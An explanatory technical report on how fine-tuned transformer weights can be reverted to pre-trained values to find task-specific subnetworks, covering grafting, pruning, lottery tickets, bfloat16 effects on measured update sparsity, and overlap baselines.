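# Finding the weights that matter in a fine-tuned transformer by reverting the rest to their pre-trained values

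## What it means to revert a fine-tuned weight

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that adapts a large neural network to a task. It can change all of the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Researchers have repeatedly found that they can revert most of the changed weights to their pre-trained values and lose little of what fine-tuning achieved. The weights that keep their new values form a task-specific subnetwork. Researchers disagree about whether this subnetwork is where the skill is located, one of many that would have worked as well, or a by-product of how training and computer arithmetic work.

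### Two rounds of training

Nearly all large language models are transformers. In pre-training, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Several of the results below come from experiments on BERT and RoBERTa, older transformers that learned to fill in hidden words instead.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to reproduce supplied answers, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, token by token. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the weights so that answers with a high score become more likely. The score can come from a program that checks the answer or from a judgement about which of two answers people prefer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes these two sources of reward and uses "RL with verifiable rewards" only for the checking program. The literature on subnetworks uses "RL" more broadly.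 Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, count direct preference optimization (DPO) as RL, although it trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. This report uses that broader sense from here on.

A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text and has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, then processes each position separately and has two or three more matrices. The version of BERT studied in *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit and Wang, 2020) has 12 blocks and 109 million weights in total, with about 590,000 in each 768 × 768 attention matrix. The matrices can also be divided into smaller units. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a single MLP neuron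 as a column from each of two matrices and a row from a third. For the definitions that follow, we can think of all the weights as one long list.

### Delta, mask and grafted model

The delta of a weight is its fine-tuned value minus its pre-trained value. "Delta" also means the whole list of these differences, which some papers call a task vector. Deltas tend to be small. Radiya-Dixit and Wang measured the angle between BERT's attention weights before and after fine-tuning and got values between 0.001 and 0.027, on a scale where two unrelated sets of weights score 0.5.

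To revert a weight is to set it back to its pre-trained value. Its delta becomes zero; the weight itself usually does not. A mask records which weights to revert: it is a list of ones and zeros, one per weight, where a one keeps the fine-tuned value and a zero reverts it. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call the result a grafted model, because it is the pre-trained model with a few fine-tuned values set into it:

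$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + m \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights, $m$ is the mask, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A mask of all ones gives the fine-tuned model, and a mask of all zeros gives the pre-trained one.

Take a network with four weights that multiplies each weight by its input and adds up the results. If every input equals one, the output is the sum of the weights.

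| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.01 |
| Delta | 0.02 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Keep the third delta, revert the rest | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Revert the third weight, keep the rest | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Keep the third weight, zero the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

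Fine-tuning moved the output from 0.70 to 1.01. The mask (0, 0, 1, 0) keeps only the third delta and gives 1.00, so the third of the four weights accounts for nearly all of the change.

Sparsity can be measured in two ways here. The mask reverts three of the four weights with almost no loss, so the mask sparsity is 75%. Training left only the second weight unchanged, so the update sparsity is 25%. Mask sparsity depends on how much loss is acceptable and how well the mask was chosen, while update sparsity can be measured without a mask. Papers call both "sparsity", which causes much of the apparent disagreement between them.

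Reverting some of a fine-tuned model's weights can improve it. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports experiments on LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Restoring 20% of the weights to their pre-trained values improved every version of the model that had been fine-tuned on 1,920 samples, one of them by 9.85%.

### Why reverting differs from pruning

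Engineers have long made networks smaller by pruning, which means setting weights to zero. Reverting a weight instead restores the value that fitted with all the others at the end of pre-training, which zeroing would discard along with the fine-tuning change. In the example, keeping the third weight and zeroing the rest gives an output of 0.40, which is further from the fine-tuned output than the pre-trained output was.

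Real models can behave the same way. Panigrahi and colleagues searched RoBERTa for masks that would preserve a skill without retraining. When they set every weight outside the mask to zero, they found no mask that captured any of the skill, even when it kept 90% of the weights. When they reverted the other weights instead, keeping a few thousand fine-tuned weights was enough. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison on larger models in *Language Models are Super Mario*. Setting 10% of the weights to zero in WizardMath-13B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, cut its score on a set of school word problems from 64.22 to 0.38. Dropping 90% of the changes that fine-tuning had made to its weights did little harm.

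Despite these two results, zeroing often works when the weights are chosen well. In the example, zeroing the two smallest fine-tuned weights leaves 0.52 and 0.40, which still add up to 0.92. Wanda, a common method based on the same principle, scores each weight by its size times the strength of the input that reaches it, and zeroes the weights with the lowest scores. Researchers usually judge the result by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). *Automatic Pruning Discovery for Large Language Models* (2025) lists perplexities for seven Llama models with half of their weights zeroed. They ranged from 4.98 to 20.21 when weights were chosen by size alone, and from 3.98 to 7.26 with Wanda. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that Wanda raised perplexity from the intact model's 4.57 to 5.54 for LLaMA-2-13B, and from 5.83 to 8.96 for the newer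 LLaMA-3-8B.

In 2020, Radiya-Dixit and Wang adapted BERT to each task by training a mask that set between 1% and 40% of its pre-trained weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. Accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, so the failure at 90% in the grafting study was probably due to the particular search it used. The collapse of WizardMath is harder to attribute to how the weights were chosen, since Yu and colleagues saw much the same result when they removed the smallest weights instead of random ones. One possible explanation is that a model can still predict ordinary text fairly well after it has lost the ability to get a long calculation right.

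Unlike reverting, pruning is also usually combined with retraining. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pruned half of an 8-billion-weight model, the standard setting, and then trained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes a comparison in which pruning in one step worked better at low pruning ratios, and alternating rounds of pruning and retraining worked better at high ones. For a fixed amount of retraining, the crossover was near 80%.

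The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018, belongs to this pruning tradition. It holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can match the accuracy of the whole when trained alone. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, looked for such subnetworks in BERT. They trained the model on a task, zeroed the smallest 10% of the remaining weights, reset the surviving weights to their pre-trained values, and repeated the cycle until the network was as sparse as they wanted. Then they trained the surviving weights once more, with all the others fixed at zero.

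Depending on the task, they could zero between 40% and 90% of the weights and still match full fine-tuning. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the subnetwork with 70% of weights at zero scored 82.6, against 82.4 for the whole model. A random mask of the same size scored 67.5. (One of the two tasks at 90%, WNLI, means little: the full model scored 54.9 there and a random mask 53.5.)

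A lottery ticket is therefore a set of weights that can learn a task by themselves, while a graft is a set of changes that carry what the full network has already learned. Panigrahi and colleagues avoided retraining because it could alter the mechanism they wanted to find. The values of the other weights matter just as much. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained random 1% subsets of small language models with RL and matched full training, whereas random masks in BERT fell far short of it. But they kept the other 99% of weights at their pre-trained values, so each subset had an intact model to work with.

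### Sufficient and necessary

Once there is a candidate subnetwork, one can test it in two directions. Keeping only the subnetwork's deltas and reverting everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Reverting only the subnetwork and keeping everything else tests whether it is necessary. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, turn each into a number. For sufficiency they take the share of the fine-tuning gain that survives:

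$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score with only the subnetwork kept} - \text{pre-trained score}}{\text{fine-tuned score} - \text{pre-trained score}}$$

Necessity is the fine-tuned score minus the score after reverting the subnetwork. In the four-weight example, the third weight passes both tests. Keeping only its fine-tuned value and reverting the other three weights recovers 0.30 of the 0.31 gain, or 97%, and reverting only the third weight lowers the score by the same 0.30.

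The agreement holds because the network is a plain sum. Suppose instead that fine-tuning added 0.20 to each of two weights, raising the output from 0.70 to 1.10, and that an answer counts as correct if the output exceeds 0.85. Either change alone gives 0.90, which is still correct, so each change is sufficient but neither is necessary.

Liao and colleagues found something close to this in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of its image network to recognise patterns in synthetic financial charts, and accuracy rose from 13.6% to 98.5%. Reverting the value and output matrices of attention left accuracy unchanged, although keeping only the changes to those matrices recovered 81% of the gain. Keeping only the MLP changes recovered 99%, and reverting them lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Training had given both parts of the network much the same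 ability, so the unchanged accuracy did not mean that the attention changes did nothing.

To test whether any equally large set of changes would have done as well, Liao and colleagues drew random sets of deltas for each layer, each as large as the attention set. On the evaluation charts, these recovered about 56% of the improvement in cross-entropy loss, an error measure that also depends on how confident the model is, compared with 75% for the attention changes. The choice of deltas therefore mattered, though random sets still recovered much of the improvement. The result also depends on the task and the measure. On a harder task, telling aircraft models apart, reverting the same attention matrices lowered accuracy by 6.1 points and reverting the MLP lowered it by 12.7. Even on the charts, where accuracy did not change, the correct answer's average lead over its nearest rival fell from 7.6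 to 6.1.

Sufficiency is the much more common test. Panigrahi and colleagues ran it on scattered weights, and Yu and colleagues ran it on random ones. Sun and colleagues copied single attention heads and neurons from a fine-tuned model into its base and measured how far an internal signal for following instructions recovered. A subnetwork that passes may still be dispensable because several others could replace it.

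### Where subnetworks come from

Researchers choose masks in three ways. The first is to learn the mask. Panigrahi and colleagues let each entry take any value between zero and one and adjusted the entries by gradient descent until the grafted model did well on the task. The second is to rank the weights by a score, most simply the size of the delta, and keep the top of the list. The third is to draw the mask at random. Yu and colleagues did this, but they also enlarged the surviving deltas to make up for the missing ones, so their model is not quite a graft in the sense above. Adewuyi and colleagues drew their random mask before training began. Weights outside such a mask end at their pre-trained values without being reverted, but the weights inside may end at different values than they would have in full training.

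Another method skips the mask and compares the weights before and after training. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for published models before and after RL, and called the weights that differed the subnetwork. In the four-weight example, this subnetwork contains the first, third and fourth weights, while the best small mask keeps only the third. The subnetwork is sufficient by construction, because the other weights didn't change and reverting them does nothing. However, the comparison doesn't show which of the changes mattered.

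Researchers have interpreted these results in four ways. Panigrahi and colleagues concluded that a small region of the network holds the skill. Yu and colleagues took the success of random masks to mean that the changes are redundant and that a large enough sample of them is sufficient. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that RL leaves most weights unchanged, while SFT changes nearly all of them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) responded in *The Path Not Taken* that RL does push many of the weights that look unchanged, but in steps so small that they are lost to rounding in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which the models store their weights.

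## How sparsity and overlap are measured

These readings depend on percentages that papers compute in different ways. "99% sparse" can refer to mask sparsity or update sparsity, and in some papers it covers only one step of a training run with hundreds of steps. Overlap percentages are also hard to compare, because the same overlap between subnetworks can be far above chance if they are small and below chance if they are large.

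### How much performance a mask must keep

Since mask sparsity depends on how much loss is acceptable, it also matters how that loss is measured. Suppose a pre-trained model answers 60% of test questions correctly and fine-tuning raises this to 80%. A search for masks then gives these invented results:

| Weights reverted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80 |
| 90% | 79 |
| 99% | 76 |
| 99.9% | 70 |
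| 100% | 60 |

Suppose a pre-trained model scores 60 and its fine-tuned version scores 80. A researcher who wants to keep 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy needs a score of 76 and reports a mask sparsity of 99%. A researcher who wants to keep 95% of the gain over the pre-trained model needs 60 + 0.95 × 20 = 79 and reports a sparsity of 90%. The second subnetwork is ten times as large as the first, although the model and the search are the same.

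The accuracy criterion fails when the pre-trained model is already good at the task. If the pre-trained model had scored 77 here, reverting every weight would still have kept more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy, so the mask sparsity would be 100% and there would be no subnetwork to study. The recovery formula above avoids this by measuring the share of the gain instead.

But that share becomes unstable when the gain is small. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, used the same formula to study on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. For this test, they kept the strongest 1% of the components that make up each matrix's delta, rather than using a mask, and scaled them up to the original size. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the starting model scored 24.38%, the fully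 trained model 27.08% and the thinned version 27.50%, a recovery of 115%. With 16 attempts per problem, those scores correspond to 117, 130 and 132 correct answers out of 480, so the 15 points above full recovery come from two extra correct answers.

Because mask sparsity also depends on the search, a published figure is only a lower limit.

### When two stored weights count as equal

For a model with $n$ weights,

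$$\text{update sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of weights that changed}}{n}$$

The difficulty is in deciding which weights changed. A bfloat16 number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the fraction. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the gap near a weight $w$ as

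$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

The brackets mean rounding down. A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, so the representable values around it are $2^{-13}$ apart, or about 0.00012. When a program rounds to the nearest value, any change smaller than half the gap disappears.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two bfloat16 weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. They wanted to allow for limited numerical precision, and pointed out that the software library PyTorch uses the same tolerance by default when it checks gradients. But the gap between bfloat16 values varies with the size of the weight, so a fixed tolerance is strict for some weights and loose for others:

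| Size of weight | Gap to the next value | Gap as share of the weight | Steps needed to exceed 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.61% | 1 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0000076 | 0.51% | 2 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 0.76% | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000048 | 0.48% | 21 |

For weights with magnitude above about 0.002, even the smallest possible change exceeds the tolerance, so the test is the same as checking for identical values. For smaller weights, the test can miss real changes. A weight of 0.0001 has to change by 10% before the test detects it.

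How much the tolerance matters depends on the model. In the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model, the median weight size is 0.025 and three quarters of the weights are larger than 0.012, according to *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026). If the sizes roughly follow a bell curve, only about 4% are small enough for the tolerance to matter.

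Some other models are much more sensitive to the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues list the sparsity of twelve RL models at four tolerances. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, sparsity rises only from 68.1% at the strictest tolerance to 68.5% at 0.00001. For Eurus-7B, trained with a preference method called KTO, it rises from 71.8% to 96.0%, so the share of weights counted as changed falls from 28% to 4%. A bfloat16 weight can only change by less than 0.00001 if it is smaller than about 0.002, so at least 24% of the weights in Eurus must be that small. Three other models also have gaps of more than 20 points. The smallest subnetworks reported at this tolerance are therefore small partly because it counts small changes as no change.

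Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if

$$|\hat{w} - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

where $w$ and $\hat{w}$ are its values before and after training. Two different bfloat16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so a pair can pass this 0.1% test only if the two numbers are identical. For weights stored in bfloat16, the test amounts to bitwise equality.

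The paper gives two examples of how a fixed tolerance fails, and the first is the problem that affects Eurus. In that example, a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a move of more than a hundred bfloat16 steps, but still counts as unchanged under the fixed tolerance. In the second, 1024.001 and 1024.002 count as different, although both round to 1024 in bfloat16. This can happen only if the numbers were stored more precisely than bfloat16.

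*PRISM* (2026) tracked two model families through RL using a looser relative test, which counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1%. About 1.5% of the weights had changed at step 20, and 5–6% at step 960. One bfloat16 step is at most 0.78% of a weight, so any weight that ended a single step from where it began counts as unchanged. The 94–95% sparsity at step 960 therefore isn't comparable with the figures from Zhu and colleagues.

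### The number format and the time between measurements

Even with bitwise equality, measured sparsity depends on which copy of the model's weights is compared. Training software commonly keeps a master copy in FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits, and makes a bfloat16 copy for computation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of the weights were identical in bfloat16 copies from successive RL steps. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that only 0.54% were identical from one step to the next in the FP32 master copy of a 30-billion-weight model.

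Measured sparsity also depends on which 16-bit format stores the weights. FP16 has ten fraction bits and bfloat16 has seven, so for most weights the gaps between adjacent FP16 values are an eighth as wide. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* reports that 9.21% of the weights had changed in FP16 after the first four optimizer steps, compared with 1.16% in bfloat16.

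Measuring sparsity in released models requires the same care. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, from its published starting point. Two repeats with FP32 master weights moved the model almost exactly as far as the original training had. Once rounded to bfloat16, the repeats had 47.8% and 47.9% of their weights identical to the starting model's, compared with 47.9% for the released model. The figure is highly reproducible, but it describes the rounded model. Determining whether rounding also explains why RL updates look sparse requires evidence about what happens during training.

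The 99% sparsity from Miahi and Belilovsky is also for one step, so it doesn't give the sparsity of a whole run. If every step changed a fresh random 1% of the weights, only about 2% would still have their original values after 400 steps. In practice, training often changes the same weights again, or moves them back. Mukherjee and colleagues saved 21 intermediate versions of a model during one RL run. On average, 7% of the weights differed between one version and the next, for a sparsity of 93%. Measured against the starting model, sparsity fell as training went on and levelled off at around 80%.

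### Two sparsities for DeepScaleR

DeepScaleR is a 1.5-billion-weight model that its developers trained with RL on mathematics problems, starting from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8% of its weights did not change. Yu, Ma and colleagues compared the same two models and got about 77%. They also tried several definitions of "unchanged":

| Test | Unchanged weights |
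|---|---|
| Relative tolerance of 0.1% (Zhu and colleagues) | 53.8% |
| Bitwise equality in bfloat16 | 77.36% |
| Difference of at most 0.00001 | 77.89% |
| Difference below 0.1% of the typical weight size in the same matrix | 83.37% |
| Difference of at most 0.0001 | 94.21% |

All the rows except the first come from Yu, Ma and colleagues. (Their "typical size" is the root mean square of a matrix's weights.)

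The tolerance can't explain the discrepancy, because adding one to a bitwise comparison can only increase the number of weights that count as equal. On the bfloat16 values that Yu, Ma and colleagues used, no tolerance could bring the figure below 77.36%, and the 0.1% test should give exactly that number. Zhu and colleagues must have compared different values or counted different weights.

The two groups probably counted changes the same way, because their figures for the earlier step, from a Qwen model to the distilled model that DeepScaleR started from, are close (2.8% and 3.06%).

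The number format is a better explanation. Yu, Ma and colleagues mention that the DeepScaleR file is stored in FP32 and that they converted it to bfloat16 before comparing. Zhu and colleagues proved that their relative test, which uses a 0.1% threshold, matches bitwise equality for weights stored in bfloat16. On an FP32 file, however, the test also counts some changes that rounding to bfloat16 would erase. For example, a weight that moves from 0.02 to 0.02003 has changed by 0.15%, so the test counts it as changed. But the move is only a quarter of the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values, and both numbers round to the same one.

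If Zhu and colleagues applied their test directly to the FP32 file, their sparsity figure would be lower, as observed. The size of the difference also roughly fits. If the starting weights and the deltas are independent and normally distributed, and 53.8% of the weights move by less than 0.1%, then about 80% should return to their old values on conversion, close to the measured 77.36%. Neither paper offers this explanation, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

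The 77% figure is better for comparison with models released in bfloat16, because the same test then applies to all of them. The choice of test has less effect on the difference between training methods. Yu, Ma and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with SFT, using the same starting model and teacher for both. Under bitwise equality, 82.40% of the weights were unchanged after distillation and 26.55% after SFT. With a tolerance scaled to each matrix, the figures were 89.51% and 27.50%.

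### Overlap and its chance level

Once two subnetworks have been found for the same pre-trained model, one can ask how many weights they share. One-sided overlap divides the number of shared weights by the size of one of the subnetworks:

$$o_A = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad o_B = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Jaccard overlap divides it by the number of weights that lie in at least one of the two:

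$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If subnetwork $A$ has 100 weights, subnetwork $B$ has 400 and they share 80, then 80% of $A$ lies in $B$ but only 20% of $B$ lies in $A$. The Jaccard overlap is 80/420, or 0.19. One-sided overlap and Jaccard overlap give different values even for subnetworks of equal size. If the one-sided overlap is 60% in both directions, the Jaccard overlap is only 0.43.

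Random subnetworks also share weights. Let $A$ have density $p$ and $B$ density $q$, and choose both at random from $n$ weights. A given weight lies in $A$ with probability $p$ and in $B$ with probability $q$, so the expected number of shared weights is $pqn$. Dividing by the size of $A$, which is $pn$, leaves $q$. The chance level of one-sided overlap is therefore the density of the other subnetwork. About $(p + q - pq)n$ weights lie in at least one of the two, since adding the sizes counts the shared weights twice. The chance level of Jaccard overlap is then approximately

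$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

For two subnetworks of equal density $p$, the Jaccard overlap expected by chance simplifies to $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.005 at a density of 1% and 0.25 at 40%. An observed overlap of 0.05 is therefore ten times the chance level at 1% density and a fifth of it at 40%. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), a study of pruning masks, gives a chance level of 0.0256 for masks that keep 5% of the weights.

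Adewuyi and colleagues used random masks, so their results can be used to check the formula. At 1% density, pairs of masks for a 1.5-billion-weight model had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.005031, against an expected 0.005. At 0.1% density, the average was 0.000498, against an expected 0.0005. With so many weights, random variation is so small that almost any departure from the chance level will be statistically significant. The result therefore depends mainly on whether the chance level is appropriate.

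Papers often divide the observed overlap by the overlap expected by chance. For one-sided overlap, this ratio is the same in both directions. Yu, Ma and colleagues found that 51.81% of DeepScaleR's changed weights also changed in a model distilled from it, and that 67.54% of the distilled model's changed weights had changed in DeepScaleR. Chance would give 16.96% and 22.11%, so both overlaps are 3.06 times the chance level. But the highest possible ratio depends on density. Two identical subnetworks have a ratio of 100 if each contains 1% of the weights, but only 2.5 if each contains 40%. A ratio of 2 therefore means an overlap of 2% at the lower density and 80% at the higher one.

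### A baseline matched on layer and weight size

The formulas above assume that every weight is equally likely to be in a subnetwork. This holds for the masks that Adewuyi and colleagues drew, which have the same density in every matrix. It doesn't hold for weights that training has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weights of the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, hardly ever change. Small weights are also more likely to show a change, since bfloat16 registers smaller movements in them. In DeepScaleR, 29.7% of the changed weights are among the smallest 10% of their matrix. (This is the median over the matrices that Yu, Ma and colleagues examined.)

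Two subnetworks can overlap well above the uniform chance level just because small weights are more likely to change than large ones. Suppose that half of a model's weights are small and half are large, and that each of two training runs independently changes a random 70% of the small weights and a random 10% of the large ones. Both subnetworks have a density of 40%, so the chance formula gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.25. But the subnetworks share 49% of the small weights and 1% of the large ones, or 25% of all weights, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.45.

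Zhu and colleagues partly address this problem by calculating a chance level for each matrix from its own density. In the thirteenth block of the models they compared, the expected Jaccard overlap ranges from 0.373 for the attention output matrix to 0.467 for the value matrix. This corrects for differences between matrices but still treats large and small weights within a matrix as equally likely to change.

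A baseline matched on both layer and weight size would first sort the weights of each matrix into groups by their pre-trained size. Powers of two are natural boundaries for the groups, because the bfloat16 gap is constant between them. If group $g$ contains $n_g$ weights, of which $a_g$ belong to $A$ and $b_g$ to $B$, the expected number of shared weights is

$$E = \sum_g \frac{a_g b_g}{n_g}$$

The matched chance level is $E/|A|$ for one-sided overlap and approximately $E/(|A| + |B| - E)$ for Jaccard overlap. In the example with two size groups, the matched chance level is 0.45, which accounts for the apparent agreement.

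Published figures give a rough estimate of how much weight size affects overlap in real models. The smallest 10% of weights contain 29.7% of the changes in DeepScaleR and 36.7% of those in the model distilled from it. Splitting the weights into two groups, the smallest tenth and the rest, raises the expected number of shared weights to about 1.6 times the number expected if changes were spread uniformly. The observed overlap was 3.06 times the uniform number, about twice the overlap expected from weight size on this crude estimate. More and narrower size groups would probably reduce the excess further.

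Matching also removes agreement that may be real. If two runs on the same task both change mainly the middle layers, comparing them against a baseline matched on layer tests only whether they changed the same weights within those layers. The uniform baseline is still useful for testing whether two subnetworks lie in the same parts of the network, but the matched baseline is the relevant one for testing whether training picks out the same individual weights. Even the matched baseline may be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues found that changes fall in stripes along the rows and columns of a matrix, and a stricter baseline would match on those as well.

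## The view that a small set of weights holds the task skill

If a small set of weights holds what fine-tuning adds, a model should be able to learn a task by changing only a few weights. An ordinary fine-tuned model should also keep the skill after nearly all its weights are reverted to their pre-trained values. Researchers have shown both, but the second result is much weaker for models trained on a single task with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models.

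### Training a delta that is mostly zero

Guo, Rush and Kim (2020), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, wanted a cheap way to store many fine-tuned versions of one model. A full copy of BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, took up 1,297 megabytes. A delta with only 0.5% non-zero entries took up 13.6. They therefore held the pre-trained weights fixed and trained the delta under a penalty on its number of non-zero entries:

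$$\min_{\delta}\; L(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \delta) + \lambda \|\delta\|_0$$

Here $L$ is the task loss, $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one.

Gradient descent can't minimize this count directly. The count stays the same while an entry shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0001, then drops by one when the entry reaches zero, so it has no useful slope. Guo and colleagues wrote each entry as $\delta_i = z_i w_i$, a trainable value multiplied by a gate between zero and one. At each training step they drew a random number $u_i$ between zero and one for every weight and set the gate to

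$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \alpha_i\right), \qquad z_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 3s_i - 1.5)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between zero and one. A closed gate is exactly zero because $3s_i - 1.5$ is negative whenever $s_i$ is below one half. With these settings, a gate opens with probability $\sigma(\alpha_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ is trainable, so the expected number of open gates is the sum of $\sigma(\alpha_i)$ over all weights. That sum changes smoothly with each $\alpha_i$, and it replaced the count in the penalty.

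Every $\alpha_i$ started at 5, which left 99.3% of the gates open. By the end of training, the penalty had closed nearly all of them, leaving an average of 1.4% of the delta non-zero (0.6% to 3.3%, depending on the task). To reach exactly 0.5%, Guo and colleagues kept the largest entries and trained those again with the mask fixed.

Their best version also gave each matrix and each bias vector a shared gate, so that training could leave a whole matrix or vector unchanged. It changed 0.5% of the weights, about 1.7 million, and averaged 80.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the same as full fine-tuning. With only 0.1% of the weights changed, it fell behind, scoring 82.5 on the validation sets against 85.0 for full fine-tuning.

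We can't infer from this result what ordinary fine-tuning does, because the penalty forced the delta to be sparse. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-large without a penalty, kept the largest 0.5% of entries in the resulting delta, and trained those entries further. This model averaged only 75.5. Either ordinary fine-tuning spreads the skill over more weights, or the size of an entry is a poor guide to its importance.

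### Searching a fine-tuned model for a graft

Panigrahi and colleagues left fine-tuning as it was and searched the finished model. They looked for the mask with at most $s$ ones that gives the grafted model the lowest task loss:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^n,\; \|m\|_0 \le s} L\big(\theta_{\text{pre}} + m \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

They searched by gradient descent, beginning with a mask $m_0$ that keeps the weights that fine-tuning had moved furthest, one in every 100,000. Each weight had a trainable number $S_i$:

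$$m = m_0 \odot (1 - \sigma(S)) + (1 - m_0) \odot \sigma(S)$$

$\sigma(S_i)$ measures how far the search has switched entry $i$ away from its starting value. It is close to zero for every entry at first, so the search starts at $m_0$. If it rises to 0.9, a weight outside $m_0$ moves 90% of the way to its fine-tuned value, and a weight inside $m_0$ moves 90% of the way back to its pre-trained value.

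The gradient shows which weights the search will add. For a weight outside $m_0$ with delta $\delta_i$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_i} = \sigma'(S_i)\,\delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The product $\delta_i\,\partial L/\partial \theta_i$ estimates how much the loss would change if the weight took its fine-tuned value. The search adds the weights for which this product is most negative. Inside $m_0$ the sign flips, and the search drops weights whose fine-tuned values raise the loss, even if their deltas are large.

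Panigrahi and colleagues took only 100 gradient steps, with a learning rate of ten million because $\sigma'(S_i)$ and the deltas are both tiny. They did not penalize the size of the mask, relying instead on the small number of steps to keep it close to $m_0$. The finished masks kept at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500.

### How much of the skill survives

The main experiments used RoBERTa-base and 13 tasks. Seven involve single sentences, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Six involve pairs, such as deciding whether a paragraph answers a question. Panigrahi and colleagues phrased each task as a blank for the model to fill in, froze the table that converts tokens into vectors, and fine-tuned everything else with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With 4,096 training examples per class, the averages were:

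| | Single sentences | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after full fine-tuning | 92.0 | 84.3 |
| Accuracy of the graft | 91.3 | 80.9 |
| Calibration error after full fine-tuning | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Calibration error of the graft | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Test answers on which both models agree | 95.2% | 88.9% |

(Two of the pair tasks use F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, in place of accuracy. The paper's text gives slightly lower agreement than its table, 93% and 86%.)

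The graft and the full model agree more often than their accuracies alone would predict. On QNLI, the paragraph-and-question task, the full model is right 88.0% of the time and the graft 84.7%. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer on about 76% of the questions, but they agree on 88.9%. Some of the extra agreement must come from questions that are hard for any model, so a better comparison would be the agreement between two separate full fine-tuning runs.

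Panigrahi and colleagues say that grafts recover at least 95% of fine-tuned performance on every dataset, which is true with 4,096 examples per class but not with 64. With 4,096, the lowest figure is 95.4%, on MNLI. With 64, three of the 13 tasks fall short. SNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, reaches 94.2%. TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, and MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, both reach 93.2%.

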